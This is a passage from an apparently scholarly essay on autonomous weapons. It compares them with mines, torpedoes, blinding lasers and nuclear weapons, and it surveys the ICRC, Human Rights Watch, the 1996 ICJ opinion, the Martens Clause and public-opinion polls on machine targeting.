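Mines could still be wrong for a reason that the states did not give. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a meeting of experts, gives such a reason for autonomous weapons. Someone using an ordinary weapon chooses to attack a specific armoured vehicle at a specific place and time. The user of an autonomous weapon supplies only a description of the target, such as armoured vehicles with a certain technical signature, along with an area and a period of operation. The user does not know which vehicle the weapon will hit, or exactly where or when. On this argument, the user therefore "is not applying their intent to each specific attack". People who lay landmines are in the same position, because they remove themselves from the decision about who will die.

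This looks like an intrinsic objection, since even with a more accurate sensor the user would not know who is going to turn up. The ICRC also recognises that it is a new kind of objection, because earlier debates about banning weapons were about their effects, whereas this one is also about the process by which people come to be attacked. The record of the mine treaties matches that description of the earlier debates.

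Taken literally, the conclusion is wrong, because a person can intend to shoot whoever comes through a door without knowing who it will be. In 1967 the owners of an empty farmhouse in Iowa rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door, and it badly wounded a thief in the leg. The state's supreme court upheld damages against them in 1971, reasoning that they could not use a device to do what they could not lawfully have done in person. It was no defence that they hadn't known who would open the door.

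A better version of the argument is that nobody forms an intention about the particular victim. The ICRC says the user's intent must be closely enough connected to the consequences of the specific attack, and that it is not enough for humans to have built, deployed and activated the weapon. This does not necessarily rule out autonomy, since the ICRC's remedies include predictable weapons, human supervision, and limits on targets, time and area.

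### A torpedo, a mine and a barrage

Heller replies that, by this argument, weapons and tactics that armed forces have used for decades without ethical objection would also be wrong. He draws on the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, who makes the same point about torpedoes and artillery in his book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022).

One example is the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew can drop it when sonar indicates a submarine is nearby. The torpedo then searches with its own sonar and homes in on what it finds. It will attack any submarine within range, even if the crew detected a different one.

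CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was an American Cold War mine that held a Mark 46 torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. It detected passing vessels by sound, compared the sounds with stored acoustic signatures to tell friendly from enemy submarines, and launched the torpedo if a Soviet submarine came within range.

Barrage fire needs no sensors. NATO defines it as fire intended to "fill a volume of space or area" rather than aimed at a given target. The gunners treat anyone in that space as a legitimate target. In a related tactic, reconnaissance by fire, troops shoot at a suspected enemy position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.

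Some of these examples are closer than others to the case that worries the ICRC. The helicopter crew usually have one submarine in mind, and the torpedo runs for only minutes. The gunners know where and when their shells will land, though not whom they will hit. CAPTOR is the best counterexample, because the officer who ordered it laid knew roughly where it would attack, but not which submarine or in which month.

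A defender of the ICRC could reply that a lack of protest does not make CAPTOR acceptable, since armies also laid landmines for decades before many people objected. The American and Soviet navies never fought each other, so CAPTOR never killed a Soviet crew and the public had little to object to. This is a fair answer to the appeal to practice, but anyone who gives it must also decide whether artillery barrages are acceptable, since they have killed a great many people whom no gunner individually chose.

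Baker also argues that an autonomous weapon can carry out its user's intentions more precisely than artillery can. A barrage hits everything in a field, including an ambulance, while a well-designed autonomous weapon could attack only the tanks. Autonomy may therefore help if what matters is that the result matches what the user wanted.

Even Sparrow, who regards autonomous weapons as wrong in themselves (*mala in se*), does not think the officer's ignorance of who will die rules out a relationship of respect between the officer and the person killed. In a 2016 passage that Heller quotes, he writes that one might think of a robot as a tool with which one person tries to kill another, "albeit an indeterminate other".

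These replies don't refute the ICRC's point about a sufficiently close connection, but that point makes the objection a matter of degree. A weapon that searches a wide area for three months has a loose connection to anything its user had in mind. The depot gun covers one fence during set hours and fires at one kind of target, so its connection to the officer's intentions is closer than CAPTOR's. By that standard, states would have good reason to limit the area and time in which autonomous weapons may operate, but little reason to forbid the gun.

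### People and submarines

Two of Heller's three examples attack submarines, and sinking a submarine may be different from shooting a person. In 2018 the ICRC noted that armed forces had generally used autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, aircraft and ships, and suggested that the ethical boundary might lie between attacking objects and attacking people. Anti-personnel mines were an exception to that practice for most of the twentieth century, and the drone test near Bakhmut in 2024 was another.

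A submarine may also have a hundred people on board. CAPTOR's sensors responded to the sound of a machine, but the torpedo would have killed the crew. If killing people without choosing them individually is wrong, it is hardly less wrong when they are inside a submarine. In a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Brehm argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. She also holds that many of the same objections apply to weapons that target objects, but that states might accept those weapons in limited circumstances.

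Her strongest argument for treating people differently is that their legal status is much harder to judge from the outside. A submarine hiding in deep water is almost certainly a warship, and the sound of its machinery is good evidence of whose it is. An army medic, however, may wear a uniform and carry a light weapon and still be protected from attack. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting and regains it afterwards, and lawyers still disagree about what counts as taking part. Detecting a rifle on camera is therefore not enough to establish that the person carrying it is a lawful target. This is a serious reason for caution, but it fails the equal-performance test.

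Brehm also cites the bans on exploding bullets and anti-personnel mines, among other precedents, to show that states can make rules that protect people but not objects. But the 1868 declaration banned exploding bullets because of the useless suffering they cause, and the Ottawa Convention covers mines that a child can set off by walking, whereas anti-vehicle mines usually need more weight. Neither ban is based on the idea that selecting a person is worse than selecting a machine with people inside it. Her further complaint, that autonomous weapons reduce people to data, is an argument about dignity and does not depend on the law on mines.

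Brehm's comparison with mines is more useful when she discusses fences. Armies fence and mark minefields to keep civilians out, and they could do the same for an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians reliably. Brehm warns that this would reverse a legal presumption. An attacker must treat a person as protected in case of doubt, but people found inside the fence might have to show that they were not targets. For example, a lost driver who could not read the warning sign would be in danger because he was inside the fence.

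A human sentry with orders to shoot anyone inside the wire would put the driver in the same danger, so the order itself is wrong. An army using a machine could also avoid this wrong if it had to show, before putting up the sign, that the weapon could recognise a lost driver. Armies may be more tempted to skip that step with machines because a fence is much cheaper than a better sensor.

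## Blinding laser weapons

In 1995 states adopted a treaty banning lasers built to blind people, before any army had used them on a large scale. Anti-personnel mines, by contrast, were in use for decades before most states agreed to ban them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the laser treaty because it seems to show that governments can give up a technology for moral reasons before people are harmed.

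The eye can focus a visible or near-infrared laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, which raises the energy per unit area about 100,000 times and may permanently destroy the tissue. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and some were developing lasers to attack sensors or eyes.

### From science fiction to an arms fair

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states interested in the weapons opposed the resolution, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

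The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, the experts discussed whether anyone was likely to manufacture such weapons and whether the weapons would blind people. They studied the technology and the medicine at the second, and compared blindness with other battle injuries at the third. At the last meeting, 37 government officials from 22 countries discussed the law. The participants disagreed about whether the rule against superfluous injury already prohibited blinding by laser, but the vast majority wanted a treaty. Outside these meetings, the ICRC met officials who found it hard to accept any limit on the harm done to soldiers in combat, especially from a weapon that could be aimed precisely and did not kill.

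States had called the 1995 review conference of the CCW to tighten the rules on landmines, and there was room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for it. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a new protocol, and only the United States opposed it outright.

American laboratories had been working on these weapons for years. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists ten programmes and cites estimates that they had cost more than $400 million. The most advanced, the Laser Countermeasure System, was mounted on an M16 rifle. The army described it as a device for disrupting enemy optics, but it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. That spring the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the device's major applications. Doswald-Beck thinks these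 products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer treat the weapons as a distant prospect.

Human Rights Watch published its research on the American programmes in May 1995, and the Pentagon began a review. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry to support a ban. On 31 August the government approved a contract for fifty of the rifle-mounted lasers. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. The army stopped the rifle programme on 5 October, and on 13 October the conference adopted Protocol IV. The protocol came into force in 1998 and had 110 parties in July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

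In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called blinding lasers the first weapon since the exploding bullet in 1868 that states had outlawed before deployment. That is roughly right, though lasers had probably injured some soldiers already. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War lost his sight when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker through a rangefinder. American military intelligence also thought it "highly probable" that lasers had caused eye injuries in the Iran–Iraq War.

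### What Protocol IV forbids

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", whether blinding is their only purpose in combat or one of several. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The article also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to anyone.

The negotiators argued over the word "specifically". The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to state that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions.

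Britain and the United States also worried that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges. Germany proposed a compromise, modelled on the ban on denying quarter, that would have prohibited orders to blind people with lasers. China objected that this would not cover a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative. In the end, Article 2 put the duty on states, which must take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use any laser system.

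The protocol allows armies to use lasers to find ranges and guide bombs, even if the beam incidentally blinds someone, and to dazzle people temporarily. It also allows states to manufacture blinding lasers, because four delegations objected that a ban on production would require verification. It does not cover lasers that kill. In 2014 the US Navy announced that a laser aboard the USS *Ponce* was ready for combat against aircraft and small boats. *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, an essay on the legal website Just Security, points out that the protocol would not stop the navy from using such a laser to burn enemy sailors to death.

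A laser aimed at binoculars passes through the lenses without damaging them and blinds the user. Article 3 exempts incidental blinding by lasers "used against optical equipment", but Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption cannot apply because this blinding is deliberate. Her reading of Article 3 is sensible. However, Article 1 covers only unenhanced vision, so it may not prohibit a weapon designed solely to blind people using binoculars, even without the exemption.

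### Whether blinding is worse than killing

The US Army had defended blinding lasers in a legal opinion that the ICRC reprints as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). Its drafter, W. Hays Parks, argued that one has to compare a weapon with others on the battlefield. Shell fragments, bullets and mines also blind soldiers, and unlike lasers they often kill. The law lets soldiers kill an enemy and does not require wounds to heal when the war ends. He concluded that blinding by laser was lawful and "more humane" than the alternatives. He added that American disability tables ranked blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities.

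The ICRC and Human Rights Watch replied with evidence about the injury. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but a burned retina does not heal. Disability specialists described how sudden blindness affects movement, reading and almost everything else a person does, and the ICRC warned of severe depression. Soldiers would also fear a silent, invisible beam that they could not detect in time.

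In its public answer, the ICRC went further and said that blindness left a person "virtually unable to work or to function independently". The Just Security essay criticizes this as a cruel view of disabled people, millions of whom lead productive and happy lives. It also objects that the ICRC seems to think death is better than disability.

The essay is right about the first point, but one can oppose the laser without thinking blindness worse than death. The ICRC claimed that 60 per cent of war casualties survive and fully recover. Suppose that the other 40 per cent all die, and that a soldier must choose between that risk and certain blindness. If he rates full recovery at 100 and death at 0, the risk is worth 60 to him. He would prefer ordinary weapons if he rated blindness at 50, even though he thought it far better than death. A soldier who rated it at 80 would prefer the laser, as many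 blind people presumably would. The answer also depends on how often lasers would blind the people they hit, which Parks thought varied with distance and the weather.

This comparison assumes that an army would use lasers instead of bullets. Human Rights Watch thought it more likely that armies would use both, first blinding a gunner and then killing him while he could not shoot back. If so, the laser would save few lives, and it would blind some soldiers who would otherwise have been unhurt. This is the best reply to the claim that lasers are humane, though it depends on a prediction about tactics.

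Parks also thought a ban would be contradictory. Under it, an army could lawfully blind soldiers riding on a tank while using a laser to measure the distance to the tank, but could not aim the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. Doswald-Beck answers that the law already distinguishes between attacking civilians and harming them incidentally in an attack on something else. It makes a similar distinction for combatants. An air force may fire small explosive shells at an aircraft with a pilot inside, but soldiers may not shoot a man with bullets that explode in his body.

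The objection to blinding also depends on what medicine can treat. The Just Security essay mentions advances in treating blindness, and Article 4 of the protocol defines permanent blindness as "irreversible and uncorrectable". If surgeons could restore a burned retina, a laser that caused only that injury might no longer fall under the ban. No medical advance would make killing a prisoner acceptable, so the protocol is a poor example of a rule against an act that is wrong in itself.

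### Why the ban succeeded

States banned blinding lasers because of the nature of the injury, which is why the ban does not cover lasers that kill or dazzle. But Sweden had made much the same argument in 1986 and 1987 without success, so the injury alone does not explain why the ban passed in 1995.

Fear that the weapons would spread helps to explain the timing. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, warned the conference about terrorists, and Japanese reports claimed that the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack had planned to use a laser against the police. The ICRC predicted that blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, although the American model was expected to cost at least $85,000. When the Pentagon cancelled that model, it said it hoped to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon. But the treaty left production of these lasers legal, so keeping them from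 criminals was probably not its main purpose.

States objected to the injury, but they probably agreed to the ban only because blinding lasers had little military value. The Pentagon had spent hundreds of millions of dollars without fully fielding any system. It sent two types to the Gulf War and used neither. After interviewing people in the American programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons would add little on a battlefield that already had long-range guided munitions. Governments exempted lasers they found useful, including those that attack optics and are especially dangerous to eyes.

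### A precedent for banning autonomous weapons

In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* urged states to ban autonomous weapons preemptively, as they had banned blinding lasers. It mainly compares the moral objections to the two weapons. The European Parliament had called deliberate blinding contrary to "the dictates of the public conscience", and many people find machine killing similarly disturbing. The report also compares the danger to civilians and the risk of proliferation. Its most useful parallel concerns related technology. Delegates in 1995 feared that a ban would restrict rangefinders and other useful lasers, but it did not.

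The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof disagreed later that month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). She combined her own study of past weapons bans with one by Sean Watts, a law professor and army reserve lawyer, to list twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, armies have not yet adopted it, the ban is narrow, and others can detect violations.

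Blinding lasers had most of the features that favour a ban. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and Crootof noted that dazzling lasers could often do the same job. She found only one such feature for autonomous weapons, an active public campaign. Armies already had autonomous weapons and valued them for tasks that require faster reactions than a human's. She called the rule that permits killing with a laser but not blinding "morally bizarre", though she thought these practical factors explained it.

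Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found mixed evidence but judged a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the immediate future. He emphasized uncertainty about the weapons' effectiveness, whereas Crootof thought they were already uniquely effective in some roles. Battlefield experience since then may have reduced that uncertainty, but governments that now know the weapons work have more reason to keep them.

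These lists describe tendencies and were drawn from the same few cases they are meant to explain. The ban on anti-personnel mines fits them poorly, since most states accepted it even though the mines were cheap, familiar and in service around the world. The recent withdrawals from that ban fit better, because the states that left put military usefulness first.

Wallach makes a more practical objection in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Blinding lasers were fairly easy to define, and investigators could prove their use afterwards. But an army can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and the difference between an autonomous version and a remotely operated one may be a few lines of code or a switch that soldiers can change after an inspection. A bullet wound at the depot fence would not show whether the gun or a remote operator had selected the man.

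Violations of the laser ban are harder to prove than Wallach suggests. Article 1 covers only lasers designed to blind. A burned retina shows that a laser blinded someone, but not that it was designed to, because a rangefinder could have caused the same burn. In 1994 the US Army maintained that its rifle-mounted laser would be lawful under a ban on weapons intended solely to blind, because its primary purpose was to disrupt optics. Investigators could still examine a captured laser's power and wavelength for clues to its purpose, whereas a captured drone might lack the autonomous mode that others of its type have.

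Human Rights Watch replies that treaty negotiators usually settle definitions last, as they did in 1995. That is true, but the delegates in Vienna were arguing about how to describe two specific products. People who want to ban autonomous weapons still disagree about whether the ban should cover sentry guns or homing torpedoes, or be limited to much more autonomous machines.

### What the precedent can show

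The laser ban shows that states can ban a weapon in advance, before armies adopt it. A leading military power dropped its opposition after years of investment, and states agreed on a text about six weeks later. But they banned one narrow kind of device that no army depended on. Autonomous weapons have been in service for decades, so a ban on the whole class would not be an advance ban. The precedent would be more relevant to a narrower rule against something armies have not yet adopted, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons.

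The laser ban offers little reason to object to machines. Protocol IV applies in the same way whether a person or a machine aims the laser. A blinding laser would be as unlawful in the sentry's hands as on the depot gun, and the protocol doesn't apply to a gun that fires bullets.

Human Rights Watch recognises this difference. It says that blinding lasers offend conscience because of the injury they cause, and autonomous weapons because a machine would determine when to take a life. It tries to connect the two by saying that both concerns are about effects on individual victims, and it counts an infringement of dignity as such an effect. But this argument requires showing that a person can suffer an indignity from an ordinary bullet because a machine fired it, and nobody had to show that for the laser ban in 1995. The ban shows that states sometimes act on conscience, but that is not evidence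 that conscience condemns a particular weapon.

The argument about proliferation also applies to autonomous weapons, since cheap autonomous drones could reach criminals and repressive governments. But the objection depends on the kind of weapon, and would be weaker for a large fixed gun that is hard to steal.

When the conference adopted the protocol, Yves Sandoz, an ICRC director, said that states did not accept that people could deliberately blind other people in any circumstances. He was objecting to a person deliberately aiming at another person's eyes. His objection offers little deeper connection to the case of the depot gun, where the complaint is almost the reverse, that no person deliberately aimed at the man at the fence.

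## Nuclear weapons and the appeal to public conscience

States banned blinding lasers by treaty, but they had no such treaty for nuclear weapons. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The judges had to work from older bans, custom and general principles. Anyone who thinks autonomous weapons are already unlawful in themselves has to argue from the same sources.

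### The Court's opinion of 1996

The advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (1996) held that a weapon needs no specific permission, because states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them. Opponents of nuclear weapons therefore had to find a prohibition. Some pointed to the bans on poison and gas, since a nuclear explosion releases radiation that sickens people. The judges replied that states understood those treaties to cover weapons whose "prime, or even exclusive, effect is to poison or asphyxiate", and had not applied them to nuclear weapons.

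The Court also observed that states had outlawed other weapons of mass destruction one at a time, each treaty "in its own context and for its own reasons". This is a problem for anyone who wants to extend an old ban to a new weapon. The reason for banning gas may also be a good moral reason to object to something else, but it does not make that illegal.

The Court found no ban in customary law either, because states were too divided over why nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Opponents argued that states had held back because they believed use was forbidden. The nuclear powers answered that they had always reserved the right to use one, and that the need had fortunately not arisen.

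That left the two general tests, on unnecessary suffering and on distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Several states argued that nobody can confine blast, heat and radiation to military targets, so every use would be indiscriminate. Britain replied that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill few civilians. The judges accepted neither argument. They noted that no state defending such strikes had specified when the strikes would be lawful or shown that they would not escalate. The judges called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the two tests, but could not conclude with certainty that every use would fail them.

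Much depended on the words "in any circumstance" in the General Assembly's question. Under the ICRC's reading of the rule on indiscriminate weapons, which considers a weapon's normal or expected uses, nuclear weapons might have been found unlawful despite Britain's examples. But because the question covered all circumstances, the example of a warship alone in mid-ocean was enough to leave a doubt.

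The judges split seven to seven on their main conclusion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided it with his casting vote. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the laws of war, but that it could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake.

The judges were less divided than the tie suggests. Three of the seven who voted no, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma, wanted a stronger conclusion and had also rejected the finding that no comprehensive ban existed. Adding the seven who voted yes, at least ten of the fourteen judges thought that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, who also voted no, objected that the Court had left the central question unanswered.

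The reservation about self-defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. The Court had said that a legitimate purpose cannot make a weapon lawful if it is unlawful in itself, and that force used in self-defence must still obey the laws of war. If using a nuclear weapon were unlawful in itself, as killing a prisoner is, a state's desperation would not matter. The judges said only that they could not rule out a right to use nuclear weapons in desperation.

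The opinion offers little support for the claim that the depot gun is already illegal. The argument from distinction is far stronger against a warhead than against a gun that covers one fence and shoots no more bystanders than a sentry did. The argument can't show that the gun is illegal if it left doubt about the warhead.

### The ban treaty of 2017

Opponents of nuclear weapons eventually put the prohibition that the Court had not found into a treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Its parties promise never under any circumstances to use, threaten to use, make or keep nuclear weapons. In the preamble they declare that any use would be contrary to the laws of war, omitting the Court's word "generally" and making no exception for a state whose survival is at stake. They also call any use "abhorrent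 to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience".

No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join, and that they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. The treaty's moral language is stronger than the Court's, but the treaty binds only the states that chose to join it.

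The reasons in the preamble mostly concern the effects of nuclear weapons. The parties cite catastrophic consequences that cross borders and harm future generations, the impossibility of caring adequately for the victims, and the suffering of those who survived the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They call a weapon with these effects "abhorrent". States could use the same word in a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they would need different reasons to apply it to a weapon like the depot gun.

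### The Martens Clause

The phrase about humanity and public conscience comes from the Martens Clause, which arose from a dispute about military occupation, not weapons. *Heed the Call*, a 2018 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, examines the clause's history. At the Hague conference of 1899, the great powers wanted a treaty setting out the rights and duties of an occupying army. Smaller states objected that the proposed rules gave civilians too little protection. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, broke the deadlock with a statement for the preamble. Where the treaty had no rule, people would still have the protection of principles that came from "usages established between civilized nations", "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

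Drafters have since put versions of the clause into many treaties, including the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the preambles of most weapons bans. Additional Protocol I has a version in its main text, which protects civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers, through principles derived from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what the clause adds to the law.

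On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that custom still binds states where no treaty applies, so a gap in a treaty is not permission. The United States took roughly this position in Geneva in 2015, when it called the clause "not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". Human Rights Watch objects that custom binds states anyway, so the words about humanity and conscience would add nothing. That is a fair point about interpretation, although diplomats trying to end a deadlock sometimes include words mainly to reassure people.

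The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese treated the Martens Clause as a guide to interpretation. If a rule is in doubt, lawyers should prefer the meaning that fits humanity and public conscience. For autonomous weapons, this approach would favour the stricter reading of Article 41, under which a gun at the fence has to recognise surrender about as well as a sentry would. It would not ban a gun that meets that standard, because no rule is in doubt in that case.

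On the most ambitious reading of the Martens Clause, humanity and conscience are independent sources of law, so a weapon that offended either would be unlawful in itself, even if no treaty or custom prohibited it. In his dissent from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, Judge Shahabuddeen argued that the clause had legal force of its own. The Court as a whole did not go that far. It said the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted", but cited it to confirm that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons, and could not conclude that every use would be illegal. This weighs against the ambitious reading, since nuclear weapons would be the obvious candidate for a ban based on the clause alone.

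The clause has had more influence on people writing treaties. In 2018 the ICRC acknowledged the dispute over whether the clause is binding law or an ethical guideline, and noted that concerns about humanity and conscience had prompted states to negotiate bans. The ban on blinding lasers came about this way.

### Human Rights Watch's case against autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons fail the tests of both humanity and public conscience. It defines these as weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and says they did not yet exist in 2018. It derives two duties from the principles of humanity: to treat people humanely, and to respect their lives and dignity. Humane treatment requires compassion, which motivates people to limit the harm they do, and ethical judgement, which they use to decide how. A machine cannot feel compassion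 or the reluctance to kill that most people have, and Human Rights Watch doubts that programmers could prepare it for every situation. Even a machine that protected life adequately could not respect dignity, because it could not understand the value of a life.

Most of this argument concerns results, as Wallach's point about empathy did. Under the standard of humanity that Human Rights Watch cites, capturing an enemy is better than wounding him, and wounding him is better than killing him. The depot gun might meet that standard better than the sentry if the army set it to wait longer before firing and gave it less lethal ammunition. Armies might not bother, but then the fault would lie in their orders.

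The part about respect for life also draws on human rights law, under which police may kill only when absolutely necessary. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that in armed conflict, the laws of war determine which killings are arbitrary. Those laws allow a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy. Such a killing would fall short of the stricter human rights standard whether a soldier or a machine did it.

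Heller charges critics of autonomous weapons with comparing machines to an idealised human being. This objection works well against claims about compassion, because frightened and angry soldiers often show none. It works less well against the claim about dignity, because someone can believe that a killer must be able to understand what he is doing without believing that soldiers are usually kind. Showing that machines perform as well as soldiers would not refute the dignity claim, but calling it a principle of humanity does not justify it either, so its proponents need a separate argument.

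Human Rights Watch relies on polls, expert opinion and the positions of governments as evidence of public conscience. It prefers experts to polls because experts have thought about the subject for longer. More than 20 Nobel peace laureates and 160 religious leaders called for a ban in 2014, and by June 2018 more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter supporting one. But signatories of open letters are self-selected, and nobody counted the experts who declined. Their reasons also varied. The religious leaders called the weapons "an affront to human dignity", while the researchers predicted an arms race that would produce the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", meaning cheap weapons that anyone could get.

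Government positions are weaker evidence of the public conscience than they appear. By 2018, 26 states supported a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and more than 100 wanted a binding treaty of some kind. Human Rights Watch also cites wide agreement that humans must keep control over the use of force, which it considers equivalent to a ban on weapons without that control. But it concedes that states have not defined "control". Governments could disagree about whether an officer who chooses an autonomous gun's area, hours and target profile has enough of it, so their agreement that humans must keep control does not show that the public conscience condemns such a gun.

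Some supporters of a ban have acknowledged the legal gap more openly. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) written in a personal capacity, the physicist Mark Gubrud found the usual legal objections inconclusive. He noted that soldiers also make mistakes in smoke and shadow, and that a missile that could call off its own attack if it detected people nearby would seem an improvement. If poor discrimination were the real worry, he argued, it would justify regulating the weapons until they improved. He wanted to declare human control as a new principle, which might not be derivable from existing law or philosophy, and hoped that the "almost universal repugnance" people felt at machine killing would win support for it. His approach avoids the difficulty that defeated the argument from poison in 1996, but it depends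 heavily on what the public finds repugnant and why.

### What the polls found

Surveys have found majorities against autonomous weapons for over a decade. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55 per cent of Americans opposed the trend towards using them. In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative surveyed more than 1,000 people from 54 countries, and 56 per cent opposed developing and using them. About a third of all respondents said their reason was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

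The polling company Ipsos has run the largest surveys. In its 2017 poll of 11,500 adults, 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons. Younger people were more willing to accept them. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* reports that 41 per cent of Americans under 35 supported using them, against 28 per cent of those aged 50 to 64.

Ipsos asked again in 2018, questioning 18,795 people in 26 countries. Of these, 61 per cent opposed using the weapons and 22 per cent supported it, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Results varied by country, though. In India 50 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent opposed, Israelis divided evenly at 41 per cent each, and in the United States 52 per cent were opposed. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2019) said the poll showed that the public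 increasingly expected governments to act.

These polls asked people how they felt about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, but didn't specify how accurate the weapons would be. Someone who imagined a robot shooting wildly would therefore have given the same answer as someone who objected to even the most accurate machine. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), an article on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out that a poll would also count a pacifist, who opposes autonomous weapons because they are weapons, as opposing autonomy.

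When Ipsos polled again in 2020, it asked opponents for their reasons. About 66 per cent said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might malfunction. This suggests that moral objections are common. But people could choose more than one reason, and it is hard to know which respondents would have changed their minds if the risk of malfunction were removed.

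### Whether opposition survives equal accuracy

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) tested whether opposition to these weapons was fixed by giving randomly chosen groups of Americans different facts about the same weapon. Opposition depended on context, and it weakened substantially when the weapons offered a greater military benefit than the alternatives, such as protecting American troops. The results cast doubt on the idea that the polls had measured a fixed moral conviction, but they show the effect of a weapon's usefulness, which is not the same as its accuracy.

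Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested the role of accuracy directly. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-approved operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander planned to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send one of two drones. A human pilot would choose the first drone's target, and a computer program would choose the second's. Respondents said which drone they preferred.

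The control group received no information about accuracy. The other four groups read figures from earlier operations on how often each type of drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents. One group read that the risk was equal, another that it was modestly higher for the piloted drone, and a third that it was much higher for the piloted drone. The last group read that the risk was equal and that officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians.

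In the control group, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. For the other groups, the study gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing that drone in one group with the odds in another. The odds were about twice as high with equal risk as in the control group. They were then about ten times higher again when the piloted drone was modestly riskier. Working forward from 7 per cent gives approximate shares for each group:

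| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

Of the groups in these studies, the equal-risk group most closely resembles the depot case, and nearly nine in ten of its members still wanted a human to choose the target. Opposition therefore persists even when accuracy is equal. The small rise from the control group is less certain, because it disappeared when the researchers either excluded people who had misremembered the risk figure or weighted the sample to match the population.

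But people can prefer a human when the risks are equal without thinking it wrong to use the machine, just as a patient may choose the surgeon she knows over an equally safe one without thinking it immoral to use the other. Respondents may also have doubted the figures. In a separate survey of 300 Americans who read no figures, the average guess was that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent. One sentence about past operations may not have changed that belief. Respondents could say at first that they wanted neither drone, but they then had to choose one, so the percentages don't measure approval of the strike.

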